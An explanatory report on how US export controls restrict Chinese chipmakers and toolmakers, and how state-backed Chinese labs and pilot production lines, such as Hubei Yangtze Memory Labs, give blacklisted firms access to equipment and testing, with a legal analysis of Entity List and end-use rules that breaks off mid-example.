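# How Chinese state-backed chip labs and pilot production lines help firms under US export controls

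## How advanced chips are made and what the export controls cut off

Since 2019 the US Commerce Department has put several of China's leading chip designers, chipmakers and toolmakers (the companies that build the machines inside chip factories) on an export blacklist, and since 2022 it has also restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China. The blacklisted firms need a working production line to develop new chips and machines, but they can no longer freely buy the equipment for one. Some of them use lines at universities, state research institutes and publicly funded test factories instead. Several of these institutions operate a pilot line, a small but complete production line for proving a chip, process, machine or material before volume production (making chips for sale in large, steady numbers at an acceptable cost).

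### One wafer, many hundreds of steps

A chip starts as a patch on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. Advanced factories, or fabs, use wafers 300 millimetres (12 inches) across and make as many as several hundred identical chips on each one at the same time. They build the chips layer by layer, repeating the same sequence of steps.

A deposition machine first coats the wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine spreads light-sensitive resist over the film. In the next step, lithography, a scanner shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and a lens shrinks the pattern onto the resist. A developing fluid washes away part of the resist, and the rest forms a stencil. An etching machine then removes the exposed film, usually with an electrically charged gas. Cleaning machines strip off the remaining resist and debris.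 Measuring machines check the width of the lines, whether the new layer lines up with the one below, and whether stray particles have landed on the wafer. The wafer then goes back for its next film. An advanced logic chip (a processor, as opposed to a memory chip) has dozens of layers, and making one takes many hundreds of steps over roughly three months.

Small errors add up over a recipe that long. If every step spoiled one chip in a thousand, 500 steps would ruin about four chips in ten. So chipmakers want the best available machine for each step, and for most steps only two or three companies make one. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography. Among American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in deposition and etching, and KLA is strong in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai of Japan supply resist coaters, cleaning machines and furnaces.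 These companies refined their products over decades on their customers' production lines, and a fab that has tuned its recipe to one machine has little reason to risk switching to another.

Chinese toolmakers together could not produce even 10 per cent of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre fab needs, according to industry experts consulted for *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Their share of the Chinese equipment market rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from 2026. But a toolmaker can increase its share of sales by selling more furnaces without being able to make a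 scanner, and CSIS thinks the gains probably come from equipment for older generations of chip.

The industry calls those generations nodes and labels them in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The number once described a real dimension on the chip but is now closer to a product name. For example, the finest metal wires repeat every 40 nm in the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in contract chipmaking. A smaller number still means smaller, more densely packed transistors, and usually a chip that is faster or uses less power. US rules treat logic chips at roughly 16/14 nm and below as advanced.

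Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether half or nearly all of its chips work, so yield largely determines the cost of each working chip. New processes start with poor yields. Engineers raise them by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the recipe, which requires a working line.

### Reaching 7 nanometres without EUV

Two families of scanner matter here. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older one. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, print much finer patterns, and ASML has never sold one to China. The finest pattern that a scanner can print in a single exposure follows from a short formula:

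half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and the smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in one pass is k₁λ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and can't physically go below 0.25. The best DUV scanners use 193 nm light and pass it through a film of water, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is therefore just under 36 nm, and fabs reach about 38 nm in practice. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33 and print at about 13 nm. Wires that repeat every 40 nm have a half-pitch of 20 nm, so an EUV scanner can print them in one pass and a DUV scanner can't.

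Fabs can produce these finer patterns with DUV by repeating steps in the patterning process. In one method, the fab splits the pattern between two masks. It exposes and etches the first, then the second, whose lines fall into the gaps between the first set. In another, the fab prints lines at twice the spacing it wants and deposits a film over them. It etches the film away except on the two side walls of each line, then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, reducing a spacing of 80 nm to 40 nm. Repeating the process halves the spacing again.

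Each extra round of patterning adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring steps, takes more time on scarce scanners, and creates another chance of misaligning a layer slightly. CSIS notes that EUV improves reliability, speed and scale, and therefore lowers cost.

Still, chipmakers can produce 7 nm chips using DUV without EUV. TSMC was mass-producing them this way by 2018. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's most advanced maker of logic chips, was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, at first fairly simple ones for mining cryptocurrency. In August 2023 the telecoms and electronics company Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a much more complex 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield was then roughly 50 per cent, against 76 per cent for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. Both companies were using DUV alone, so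 the lack of EUV can't explain the gap. Operating experience and the quality of the installed machines are more likely causes, though the two chips may also have differed in size, which affects yield.

Below 7 nm, the method becomes harder to justify commercially. As of 2023, no major international chipmaker had mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV. CSIS judged in a 2026 analysis that the equipment controls had effectively kept China from going beyond the 7 nm node in the near term.

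### Controls on buyers and controls on machines

Some US export controls apply to anything a named organisation wants to buy, while others apply to an item or its intended use, regardless of the buyer.

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. It is maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The test, set out in BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The government does not have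 to prove a violation, so a listing is evidence of little more than official suspicion.

Once an organisation is on the list, anyone who wants to send it an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence. Officials review applications under the policy given in each entry, which for most of the firms discussed here is a presumption of denial. As well as goods shipped from America, US jurisdiction can cover foreign products with enough American content and, under the foreign direct product rules, some products that foreign companies make with American technology or machines. For entries marked Footnote 5, it also extends to certain foreign-made chipmaking tools.

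The controls on items and end uses came in three main rounds. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for certain advanced equipment sent to China, and for any item under its jurisdiction that was going to a Chinese fab making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

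- logic chips with non-planar transistors (three-dimensional designs such as FinFET) at 16 or 14 nm or below
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nm half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS presumes it will deny licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs above that line. The same rule barred "US persons" from supporting production at such fabs without a licence, and required licences for items that Chinese companies would use to develop or build chipmaking equipment. These restrictions don't depend on the Entity List, so they can affect a research body that BIS has never listed.

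The restriction depends on what the seller knows. Nearly all machines that can make 7 nm chips can also make 14 nm or older ones, and industry sources told CSIS that fabs sometimes carry over more than 90 per cent of their equipment between those nodes. A supplier who ships a machine for 28 nm production may be unable to check where it ends up.

On 17 October 2023 BIS added more types of equipment to its controls and revised the limits on US persons. The Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own equipment controls that summer and autumn. These mattered at least as much, because until then SMIC could buy from both countries largely without restriction.

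The third round of controls came on 2 December 2024. The law firm Thompson Hine counts 24 types of equipment and three types of software under new controls. Covington, another law firm, describes new categories that include design software for repeated patterning, software that makes controlled DUV scanners more productive, and know-how that increases the number of wafers such a scanner processes per hour by more than 1 per cent. These categories seem clearly aimed at the DUV route to 7 nm. BIS also extended its jurisdiction to certain foreign-made machines that contain even one chip made with US-designed equipment, but exempted suppliers in several allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

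### The main firms on the list

Huawei was the first target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed the company and 68 affiliates from 16 May 2019, with a presumption that export licences would be denied, and cited a US indictment over dealings with Iran. The listing hurt less than Washington expected because Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, could still have its chips made abroad, mainly by TSMC. In May 2020 BIS blocked foreign fabs from using US technology to make HiSilicon's chips, and in August it extended the block to chips from any designer if Huawei was the buyer. Huawei's phone business then collapsed. It sold 240 million phones in 2019 and, according to CSIS, told investors early in 2023 that it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

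The U.S. Department of Commerce also put SMIC on its Entity List, on 18 December 2020, but on much softer terms. It cited SMIC's links with the Chinese military, yet presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Hardly any machine is unique to those nodes, so the rule stopped little except EUV. CSIS, citing a Reuters count of Commerce documents, reports that BIS approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Industry sources said that approvals for SMIC's most advanced sites mostly ended after August 2021. BIS did not close the gap in its written rules until December 2024, when it adopted a presumption of denial for all items going to SMIC except those for older 200-millimetre wafer lines.

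The US Bureau of Industry and Security added YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), China's leading maker of NAND flash, to the Entity List on 16 December 2022. Its notice, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), gave the reason as the risk that YMTC might divert controlled items to firms already on the list, including Huawei. The same notice added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese maker of lithography machines.

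BIS did not list most of the other big toolmakers until 2 December 2024, when it listed 140 organisations at once. They included Naura, Piotech and ACM Research (Shanghai), which BIS accused of aiding chip production for military use, and SiCarrier, which it described as a risk because it might help Huawei. BIS did not list the etching specialist AMEC, but removed its "validated end-user" status at AMEC's own request. That status had let suppliers ship approved items to AMEC without individual licences.

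The list names legal entities one by one, so subsidiaries of listed companies can fall outside it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. The agency's newest rule, from November 2026, deals mainly with AI chips and overseas data centres.

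### What a listed firm loses

The export controls most obviously cut off new machines, but for several years this was the least complete restriction. SMIC bought heavily before and after its listing. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan, just ahead of those countries' own controls. A firm that bought in time has a fab full of foreign machines, but it has trouble keeping them running and getting more out of them.

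Chipmaking machines need replacement parts and maintenance because plasma erodes the inside of etching chambers, and pumps and valves fail. According to the think tank CSIS, the US aimed in 2022 to push Chinese fabs back below the level they had already reached by cutting off parts, maintenance and advice as well as equipment. SMIC did not fall back, but YMTC had to drop its plans for a 232-layer memory chip, at least for a time. According to later press reports, YMTC was restarting advanced production with subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, and better Chinese ones. Industry sources told CSIS that South Korean firms were selling parts and subsystems in place of American ones. One source called illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others dismissed rumours that whole machines were being diverted, but none offered proof.

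Suppliers also normally send engineers to install, repair and tune their equipment. American citizens and companies now need a licence to do this at an advanced Chinese fab. SMIC kept receiving technical advice from non-Americans after October 2022, again according to industry sources, and South Korean firms trained Chinese staff in maintenance. ASML evidently still does some servicing in China, since the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar it from selling or servicing chip machines there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

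Chip-design software is easier to copy than manufacturing equipment, but it goes out of date without updates. The American companies that dominate the market have been unable to renew Huawei's licences or send it updates since 2020. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei most likely designed the Mate60 processor with pirated copies. According to Covington, the December 2024 package also specified how the controls apply to software keys, the codes that unlock a program or keep it working.

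A listed firm also loses its development partners, which it can't replace by stockpiling. Chipmakers and toolmakers develop a new process together by running wafers, often years before either has anything to sell. SMIC had been planning to develop an EUV process with European laboratories such as imec, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and toolmakers share a line. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was ready to ship the scanners. The Dutch government withheld the export licence under American pressure, and SMIC lost both the scanners and the partners who would have helped it learn to use them.

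## What a pilot line is and who runs the Chinese ones

Imec, the Belgian centre where SMIC had hoped to develop its EUV process, is the best-known example of a research line shared by competing companies. The Flemish government helped found it in 1984 and still pays part of the cost, but most of its income comes from industry. Chipmakers, toolmakers and materials suppliers pay to join its research programmes, send engineers to Leuven and run wafers on a common 300 mm line. Toolmakers can test how their machines work in sequence with other companies' machines, and chipmakers can try a process before buying the equipment for it. France has a similar centre in Grenoble, CEA-Leti, and New York State has one in Albany.

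It is ordinary for a government to pay for a shared chip line, so China's labs aren't suspicious merely because they have one. For export controls, it matters more who controls each lab and who uses it.

### Between the cleanroom and the factory

Chinese officials call this stage of development *zhongshi* (中试), short for "intermediate trial". The industry ministry and the state planning agency made it a policy priority in January 2024. The Chinese text of that policy, *制造业中试创新发展实施意见*, defines it as the transitional trial that takes a new product from trial manufacture into production. The definition also covers products other than chips, such as tractors and chemical reactors.

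A chip pilot line must have every machine needed for the process it tests, so that a wafer can go through all the steps without leaving the line. A lab that owns a good etching machine and little else can test etching, but it can't show whether the etched layer survives the next two hundred steps. The number of steps depends on the product. A line for advanced memory chips must carry out many hundreds, while a packaging line starts with finished wafers, cuts them up and connects the chips to each other or to a base.

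The line is also small, mainly because it has only one or two machines of each kind. Suppose it has one scanner for its finest layers, which exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time. That gives about 100,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the line can finish at most about 2,500 wafers a month, even without interruptions. Engineers constantly interrupt a pilot line for experiments, which are its main purpose. They want a recipe that works, a measured yield, or evidence that a new furnace doesn't contaminate wafers. They may also sell some of the chips, but they don't choose what to run based on sales.

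The table compares such a line with its neighbours. The wafer numbers are typical magnitudes, and real facilities overlap.

| Facility | Usual wafer | Process | Wafers a month | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cleanroom | Fragments, or wafers up to 200 mm | Single steps and simple devices | A few to a few dozen | Staff, students, some paying visitors |
| Pilot line | The size used in production: 300 mm for advanced silicon chips | Every step under test, one or two machines of each kind | Hundreds to a few thousand | The owner, its partners, or any paying company |
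| Company's development fab | Same as in the company's factories | Every step | Up to several thousand | The company's engineers and invited suppliers |
| Volume factory | 300 mm for advanced silicon chips | Every step, many machines of each kind | Tens of thousands | The owner, or customers who order finished wafers |

A company's development fab can have the same machines as a shared pilot line, so the main difference is who can use them. University cleanrooms are open to more people but are less useful to chipmakers. A student can make a working transistor on a fragment of silicon with machines that cannot hold a 300 mm wafer, but a chipmaker would learn little about production from it.

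The name of a facility's owner doesn't show what kind of facility it is. Shanghai Jiao Tong University runs CHIPX (Chip Hub for Integrated Photonics Xplore) in the city of Wuxi, which has a pilot line for photonic chips, which process signals as light. Nikkei Asia's early 2025 article *China's state-backed labs provide a lifeline for US-blacklisted chip suppliers* calls it China's first line for high-end photonic chips.

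### The state programme

On 10 September 2024, the General Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued *工业和信息化部办公厅关于加快布局建设制造业中试平台的通知* (2024), a notice on speeding up the construction of pilot platforms for manufacturing. Nikkei Asia appears to be describing this notice when it reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive that month telling cities and provinces to promote pilot platforms in many industries until 2027. The date, the 2027 target and the range of industries all match. MIIT is part of the State Council, which probably explains the attribution, but a notice from a ministry's general office carries much less weight than a cabinet directive.

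The notice puts into practice the January 2024 policy, which MIIT wrote with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency. The policy's English translation, *Implementation Opinions on the Innovative Development of Pilot Testing* (2024), includes a goal of five world-class pilot platforms by 2025. The official explanation, published by China Electronics News as *建设现代化中试能力 优化中试发展生态* (2024), starts with domestic problems. Only 37.3 per cent of China's larger industrial companies did any research and development in 2022, and the existing platforms had scattered functions and gave poor service. The policy's opening lines also cite weak "independent and controllable" capability, the usual official phrase for the ability to manage without foreign suppliers. Export controls make this weakness more urgent, but the programme would make sense without them.

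Chips are a small part of MIIT's 2024 notice. Integrated circuits are number 23 of the 39 fields listed, and their entry is two lines long. In it, MIIT tells platforms to help chip companies improve the design and reliability of their products, to test a wider range of things on pilot production lines, and to connect suppliers with users. MIIT sets no targets there for nanometres, wafers or machines.

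Some of what chipmakers need comes under other headings. The resins in photoresist and the ultra-pure chemicals used in fabs belong to petrochemicals, number 1 on the list. MIIT's *首批工业和信息化部重点培育中试平台初步名单* (2025), a preliminary list of the first group of platforms the ministry chose to favour, has 79 in raw materials alone. The petrochemical platforms include one for advanced chip-packaging materials, run by a Shenzhen institute, and one for modern coal chemistry. Xinhua's *China to build more pilot-scale testing platforms for new materials* (2024) reports a parallel government plan for about 300 local new-materials platforms and 20 high-level ones by 2027. Counting only the platforms labelled "integrated circuits" would therefore miss some that matter to chipmakers, while counting the whole programme would include hundreds unrelated to chipmaking.

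The 2024 notice doesn't commit a specific sum. MIIT encourages local governments, companies and banks to share the cost, and suggests that governments buy the platforms' services or subsidise a line after its owner has built it. Owners can also claim the usual tax relief for research. The programme directs support to platforms and gives them official status, but anyone building a chip line must still find most of the money elsewhere.

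MIIT gives priority to platforms with a strong public role, but two of the six models it accepts are less open. In one, a leading company builds a platform for its own products. In the other, a company opens its line to outsiders only when it has spare capacity. The remaining four are government-funded public services, platforms at universities and institutes, joint projects between several kinds of owner, and open platforms that companies run commercially.

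### What it takes to qualify

MIIT revised the scheme on 10 November 2025 with a notice on building the platforms more systematically, *工业和信息化部办公厅关于进一步加快制造业中试平台体系化布局和高水平建设的通知* (2025). Provinces now choose a reserve list, the ministry picks its favoured platforms from that list, and the best can become national platforms. Three types of investor replace the six models: governments, universities and institutes, and companies. MIIT also warns local officials against rushing in all at once and building duplicate platforms, which suggests that some had done so.

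The expanded entry for chips covers design, manufacturing, packaging and testing, and adds sensors, optical chips, design software and chiplets, which are small chips that work together in one package. MIIT also wants platforms to test whether new structures, materials and processes can work at production scale. It calls these "new-path" technologies. The phrase may refer to ways of improving chips that don't depend on finer lithography, which would suit an industry without EUV scanners.

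But the requirements for getting on the reserve list are modest. A platform needs equipment or facilities that originally cost at least 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). A single new immersion scanner, the best kind of DUV machine, costs dozens of times that. The platform also needs five full-time technical or managerial staff, and must have served at least five companies and either put one new product into production or tested one major state-recognised innovation. Its services must earn 10 million yuan a year, or 5 per cent of the main revenue of its host organisation.

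MIIT's application form includes a model answer for an integrated-circuit platform that makes humidity and motion sensors. One of its machines can process 10,000 four-inch wafers a year, which is about as much silicon by area as 93 twelve-inch wafers a month. An official "integrated-circuit pilot platform" may therefore be far from able to prove a 7 nm processor or a modern memory chip.

Applicants must also list their equipment with its brand and place of origin, and grade each item from L1, where China can't yet do without foreign suppliers, to L4, where it fully can. The form then gives the percentage of items graded L4. Applicants separately report how many tests they did in the year on Chinese-made machines, materials, software and processes. A lab full of foreign machines would score badly on the first measure, yet Nikkei Asia's sources say that blacklisted firms use these labs partly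 because they offer easier access to foreign technology. The aims of replacing foreign technology and providing access to it can coexist for a while, because a good foreign machine is the obvious benchmark for a new Chinese one, and a lab that replaces its foreign machines too early loses that benchmark.

The form would be a useful source on who gets help, because applicants must name every company they served and say how long each project took. But MIIT plans to publish only the part that lists services, equipment and a contact, and it tells applicants to remove sensitive information first.

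Local governments adapt the scheme to their own industries. Shanghai's economic commission (SHEITC) puts semiconductors first in its 2025 guide to building pilot platforms, *上海市制造业中试平台建设指引（2025版）*, and wants the work closely tied to the needs of volume production lines. In January 2026, Wuhan's economy and information bureau (市经信局) invited applications for Hubei province's own list. Hubei's equipment threshold is the same as MIIT's, but it requires only three corporate customers and 5 million yuan of service income.

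Some of the best-known labs opened before the scheme began. Yongjiang Laboratory in Ningbo, for example, dates from 2021. The ministry is organising and ranking a kind of institution that provinces, cities and universities had already begun to build.

### The owners

The central government owns the Institute of Microelectronics in Beijing through the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research organisation. The Academy and the Shanghai government set up Zhangjiang Laboratory in 2017. Both labs have a wider role than running a pilot line for industry, and both take part in China's lithography effort.

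Provinces and cities back most of the labs that Nikkei Asia names. The most important for mainstream chips is Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs in Wuhan, whose formal name is Hubei Yangtze Pilot-Line Services. According to unnamed sources, engineers from the blacklisted memory maker YMTC use the lab's 12-inch pilot line to verify new designs. The Hubei government approved the lab, and a government official leads it.

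Hubei also backs JFS Laboratory in the same city. JFS has pilot lines for compound semiconductors, mainly gallium nitride and silicon carbide, which handle high voltages better than silicon and are used in cars, power supplies and aircraft. It has others for silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data on and between silicon chips. The lab says it has recruited scientists who studied at Cambridge, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University.

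Yongjiang Laboratory opened a research and development line in 2024 for very small optical parts and for heterogeneous integration, which means combining separately made chips in one device. The lab had 400 staff that year and planned to have 800 scientists in 2025 and 3,000 by 2030, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year after 2025. Many of the recruits may not work on the line.

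Nikkei Asia reports that pilot platforms for sensors, packaging, testing, materials and compound semiconductors have also opened in Guangzhou, Tianjin, Zhengzhou and Shenzhen. This work is useful, but little of it bears directly on the chips that the export controls target. Of the four labs the article describes in any detail, it identifies only Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs as having a 12-inch line.

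Universities also run pilot lines. The clearest case is CHIPX, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University operates in a city with a large chip industry, about 130 kilometres from its campus. The university planned to offer services to outsiders from the first quarter of 2025.

Finally, industry centres are legally companies and sell development work to the chip industry. One is the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center, whose certificate entry at the British standards body, BSI's *Shanghai IC R&D Center Co., Ltd*, covers process development, chip testing and design services for chip manufacturing. These are close to the services a pilot line sells, but the certificate doesn't show how many wafers the centre can run. The Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center in Beijing and the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Equipment & Materials Industry Innovation Center are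 companies of the same general type.

Beijing's city government has paired experimental lines with production lines under a plan called the "Double 1+1 Project". China Daily's *Beijing E-Town Technology Corporation Limited* describes a state-backed company in the city's south-eastern development zone that exists to carry out the plan. The pairing makes sense for engineers because a recipe that works on one line doesn't have to be moved far to the other.

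### What "independent" means

Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs calls itself an "independent legal entity". As one, it can own machines, sign contracts and hire people in its own name. It is also legally separate from YMTC and any other user, which matters because the Entity List names organisations individually. This legal status doesn't show who decides what the pilot line runs.

MIIT also defined a pilot platform as a legal entity in 2024. In 2025 it redefined a platform as a "carrier" for pilot services, which an existing organisation can host. The platform must now be "relatively independent" of its host in staff, money and assets, and Hubei's scheme has the same condition. A university department or a company division could meet it with separate accounts and its own employees, while the host still appointed the director, approved the budget and chose the customers. The ministry's test is therefore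 mainly about orderly management, and passing it doesn't prove to a foreign supplier that the host has no control.

Control of a lab can be judged by who appoints its head, who holds most of the votes, who paid for the machines, and whose wafers go first when two users want the same scanner. Only some of this is known for Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs. The identity of the official in charge suggests that the province controls it. Nikkei Asia calls PMISH, a Shanghai maker of measuring machines that BIS blacklisted in December 2024, a "key stakeholder", which could mean a shareholder or just a project partner. PMISH says it is working on advanced packaging, special sensors and optoelectronics, which gives it a good reason to take part but doesn't show that it runs the lab.

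YMTC's position is harder to assess. Being a regular customer doesn't give a company control of a lab, but if one customer used most of the line's capacity, the lab would depend on it in practice, regardless of who owned the lab. Hubei state funds are also large shareholders in YMTC, so the lab could be independent of YMTC and still answer to one of its owners.

A chip company's ownership can also change while its factory stays the same. In June 2026 YMTC announced that it would sell 39 per cent of Wuhan Xinxin, a company that makes chips to order, to a local state investment company. According to Caixin's *Chipmaker YMTC Cedes Control of Foundry Unit Ahead of Mega IPO* (2026), the sale would cut YMTC's holding from 68.2 per cent and transfer control to the buyer. YMTC would keep about 29 per cent. Xinxin would remain a separate legal entity with the same machines and presumably the same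 engineers and customers. Caixin presents the sale as a tidying-up before YMTC's stock market listing. Someone who checked only Xinxin's legal form would miss the change of control, while someone who checked only majority ownership would overlook YMTC's remaining stake and conclude that the two companies were no longer connected.

A chipmaker's research subsidiary is a simpler case, because the parent is meant to control it. SMIC set one up in Shanghai in 2015 to develop a 14 nm process, with Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm and imec as minority shareholders. Such a company is legally separate and may have distinguished partners, but the majority owner decides what it works on. If it has a complete line, that line can technically do everything a shared pilot line does, but it is still a company's development fab unless outsiders can book time on it under published terms. It would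 still have fit one of MIIT's 2024 models, a platform that a leading company builds for itself. To get on the 2025 reserve list, it would have to show that it has outside customers.

Whether a line counts as a pilot line depends on its purpose, so a commercial fab that runs trials is still a factory. It may let a toolmaker try a machine on a few hundred wafers, but the trial takes time away from paying customers' orders, and a faulty machine can contaminate the rest of the line. An experimental line can also become a production line. Where the two stand side by side, as in Beijing's scheme, the owner could start selling the experimental line's output without changing the line's name. Wafer numbers and delivery records would show the change. A line that ships similar quantities of the same chip to customers month after month is in production, and a seller of controlled equipment would need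 to treat it as a chip factory even if it is called a laboratory.

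## What a lab may obtain that a blacklisted firm may not

A blacklisted chipmaker needs a licence for anything under US jurisdiction, even a replacement valve. An unlisted lab needs one only for certain items and certain uses. This difference is greatest for ordinary goods such as spare parts, chemicals and older machines. There is little difference for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which requires a licence for any buyer in China.

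### Who counts as a party

The Entity List applies to a sale when a listed organisation is a party to it. BIS defines four kinds of party abroad. The purchaser agrees to buy the goods. The intermediate consignee, often a freight forwarder or a bank, takes possession of them along the way. The ultimate consignee receives them. The end-user is whoever "receives and ultimately uses" them, and is often also the purchaser or the ultimate consignee.

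BIS (2020) amended its rules to clarify that the license requirement applies whether a listed firm is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end-user. So a blacklisted firm can't avoid the requirement by ordering a machine and having the supplier ship it to a friendly lab. But a firm that only pays the lab for a test has none of these four roles, because it takes no part in the sale of the machine.

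In advice that predates its rule on majority-owned affiliates, BIS told exporters that subsidiaries, parents and sister companies of a listed firm are legally distinct from it, so the licence requirements for the listed firm don't automatically apply to them. But a company that acts as an agent, front or shell to get the listed firm something it couldn't buy is probably breaking the rules, whether or not the two are related. BIS advises exporters to check that an affiliate is a separate legal entity and that the goods won't end up with the listed firm. Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs calls itself an "independent legal entity", which addresses only the first point.

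BIS can also act against a lab without listing it. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* allows officials to tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. One ground is an unacceptable risk that the customer is a front for a listed organisation or is helping one to get round its licence requirement. Outsiders learn of such a notice only if someone discloses it, so a lab's absence from the Entity List doesn't prove that every American supplier is free to sell to it.

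### What an unlisted lab still needs a licence for

Some limits on an unlisted lab come from the item, such as the licence requirement for advanced chipmaking machines. Others come from what the lab will do with its purchase. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, better known as section 744.23, contains four requirements that matter to chip labs. In the version that BIS last updated in February 2025, a seller needs a licence for:

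- any item under US jurisdiction, if the seller knows it is for developing or producing chips at a facility that produces advanced-node chips
- most chipmaking equipment, materials, software and know-how, if the seller knows the facility produces chips but doesn't know whether they are advanced
- chip-design software, if the seller knows someone will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China
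- any item on the US control list, if the seller knows it is for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China

The rule also covers facilities whose capability is unknown, so a seller can't avoid it by not asking. US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, so deliberately ignoring the signs doesn't exempt a seller either.

The requirement on chipmaking equipment may cause the most trouble for pilot lines. JFS Laboratory in Wuhan helps Chinese toolmakers verify their own laser-cutting and etching machines, according to Nikkei Asia. The regulations define "development" as every stage before serial production, including the testing of prototypes. An American supplier would therefore seem to need a licence to sell the lab a listed type of measuring machine for checking a prototype etcher, even if the lab makes no advanced chips.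 The requirement does not cover goods too ordinary to appear on the control list.

BIS usually presumes denial of licence applications for Chinese buyers under section 744.23, but it reviews an application case by case if a foreign product performs the same function and doesn't need a licence under that section.

Much of the work at the labs Nikkei Asia describes still falls outside the advanced-node requirement. BIS excludes assembly, testing and packaging that don't change a chip's technology level, so much of Yongjiang Laboratory's work on combining separately made chips should be excluded. The definition of an advanced-node chip covers logic, DRAM and NAND, so gallium nitride power chips at JFS and photonic chips at CHIPX don't normally count as advanced-node.

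Hubei Yangtze Memory Labs has less room under the export controls. YMTC's planned 232-layer chip far exceeded the 128-layer threshold for NAND, so the new designs its engineers verify at the lab probably do too. Yet Nikkei Asia's unnamed sources say this lab in particular has better access to foreign equipment and services. They could mean equipment outside US jurisdiction, or machines the lab bought before the rules tightened. Some suppliers may also believe a line that only verifies designs isn't "producing" anything.

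### A line that develops chips but does not sell them

The advanced-node requirement applies only where production takes place, but the regulations define "production" broadly, to include product engineering, inspection and testing as well as manufacture. A pilot line that never sells a chip may therefore still be covered. BIS took the same broad approach in answers to exporters in December 2023. According to *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), by the US law firm Morgan Lewis, a "facility" includes places that carry out late-stage engineering or early-stage manufacturing, as well as research fabs that do development and product engineering, even if they never manufacture in volume.

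One exporter asked BIS about a narrower case, a research line that makes only prototypes, doesn't sell them and can't do serial production. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing, Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024) reports that BIS said it needed more information to answer and suggested that the exporter request an advisory opinion, a written ruling on specific facts.

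The definitions leave room for argument. "Development" expressly includes "pilot production schemes", which seems to exempt pilot lines, but engineers use these lines to raise yields and settle a recipe for the factory, and that is hard to distinguish from product engineering. The Chinese industry ministry's definition of a pilot trial is also close to BIS's "early-stage manufacturing", so a lab that has applied for official status as a pilot platform will struggle to persuade an American supplier that it does only research.

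What a lab may obtain also depends on the building it is for, because BIS defines a chip fabrication facility as the building where production at the restricted level takes place. ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts*, a law firm's guide to the rules, concludes that a building with both advanced and older lines is covered as a whole, while a sale to a separate building may be allowed if the supplier confirms that the work there is unrestricted. A university could therefore change its legal position by moving a 28 nm experiment out of a building that houses a 7 nm line and into a separate one.

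### One measuring machine, three arrangements

Suppose an unlisted lab that works only on older chips buys an American machine that measures the thickness of films on a wafer. Exporting the machine to China doesn't by itself require a licence. A blacklisted chipmaker would like to use the machine.

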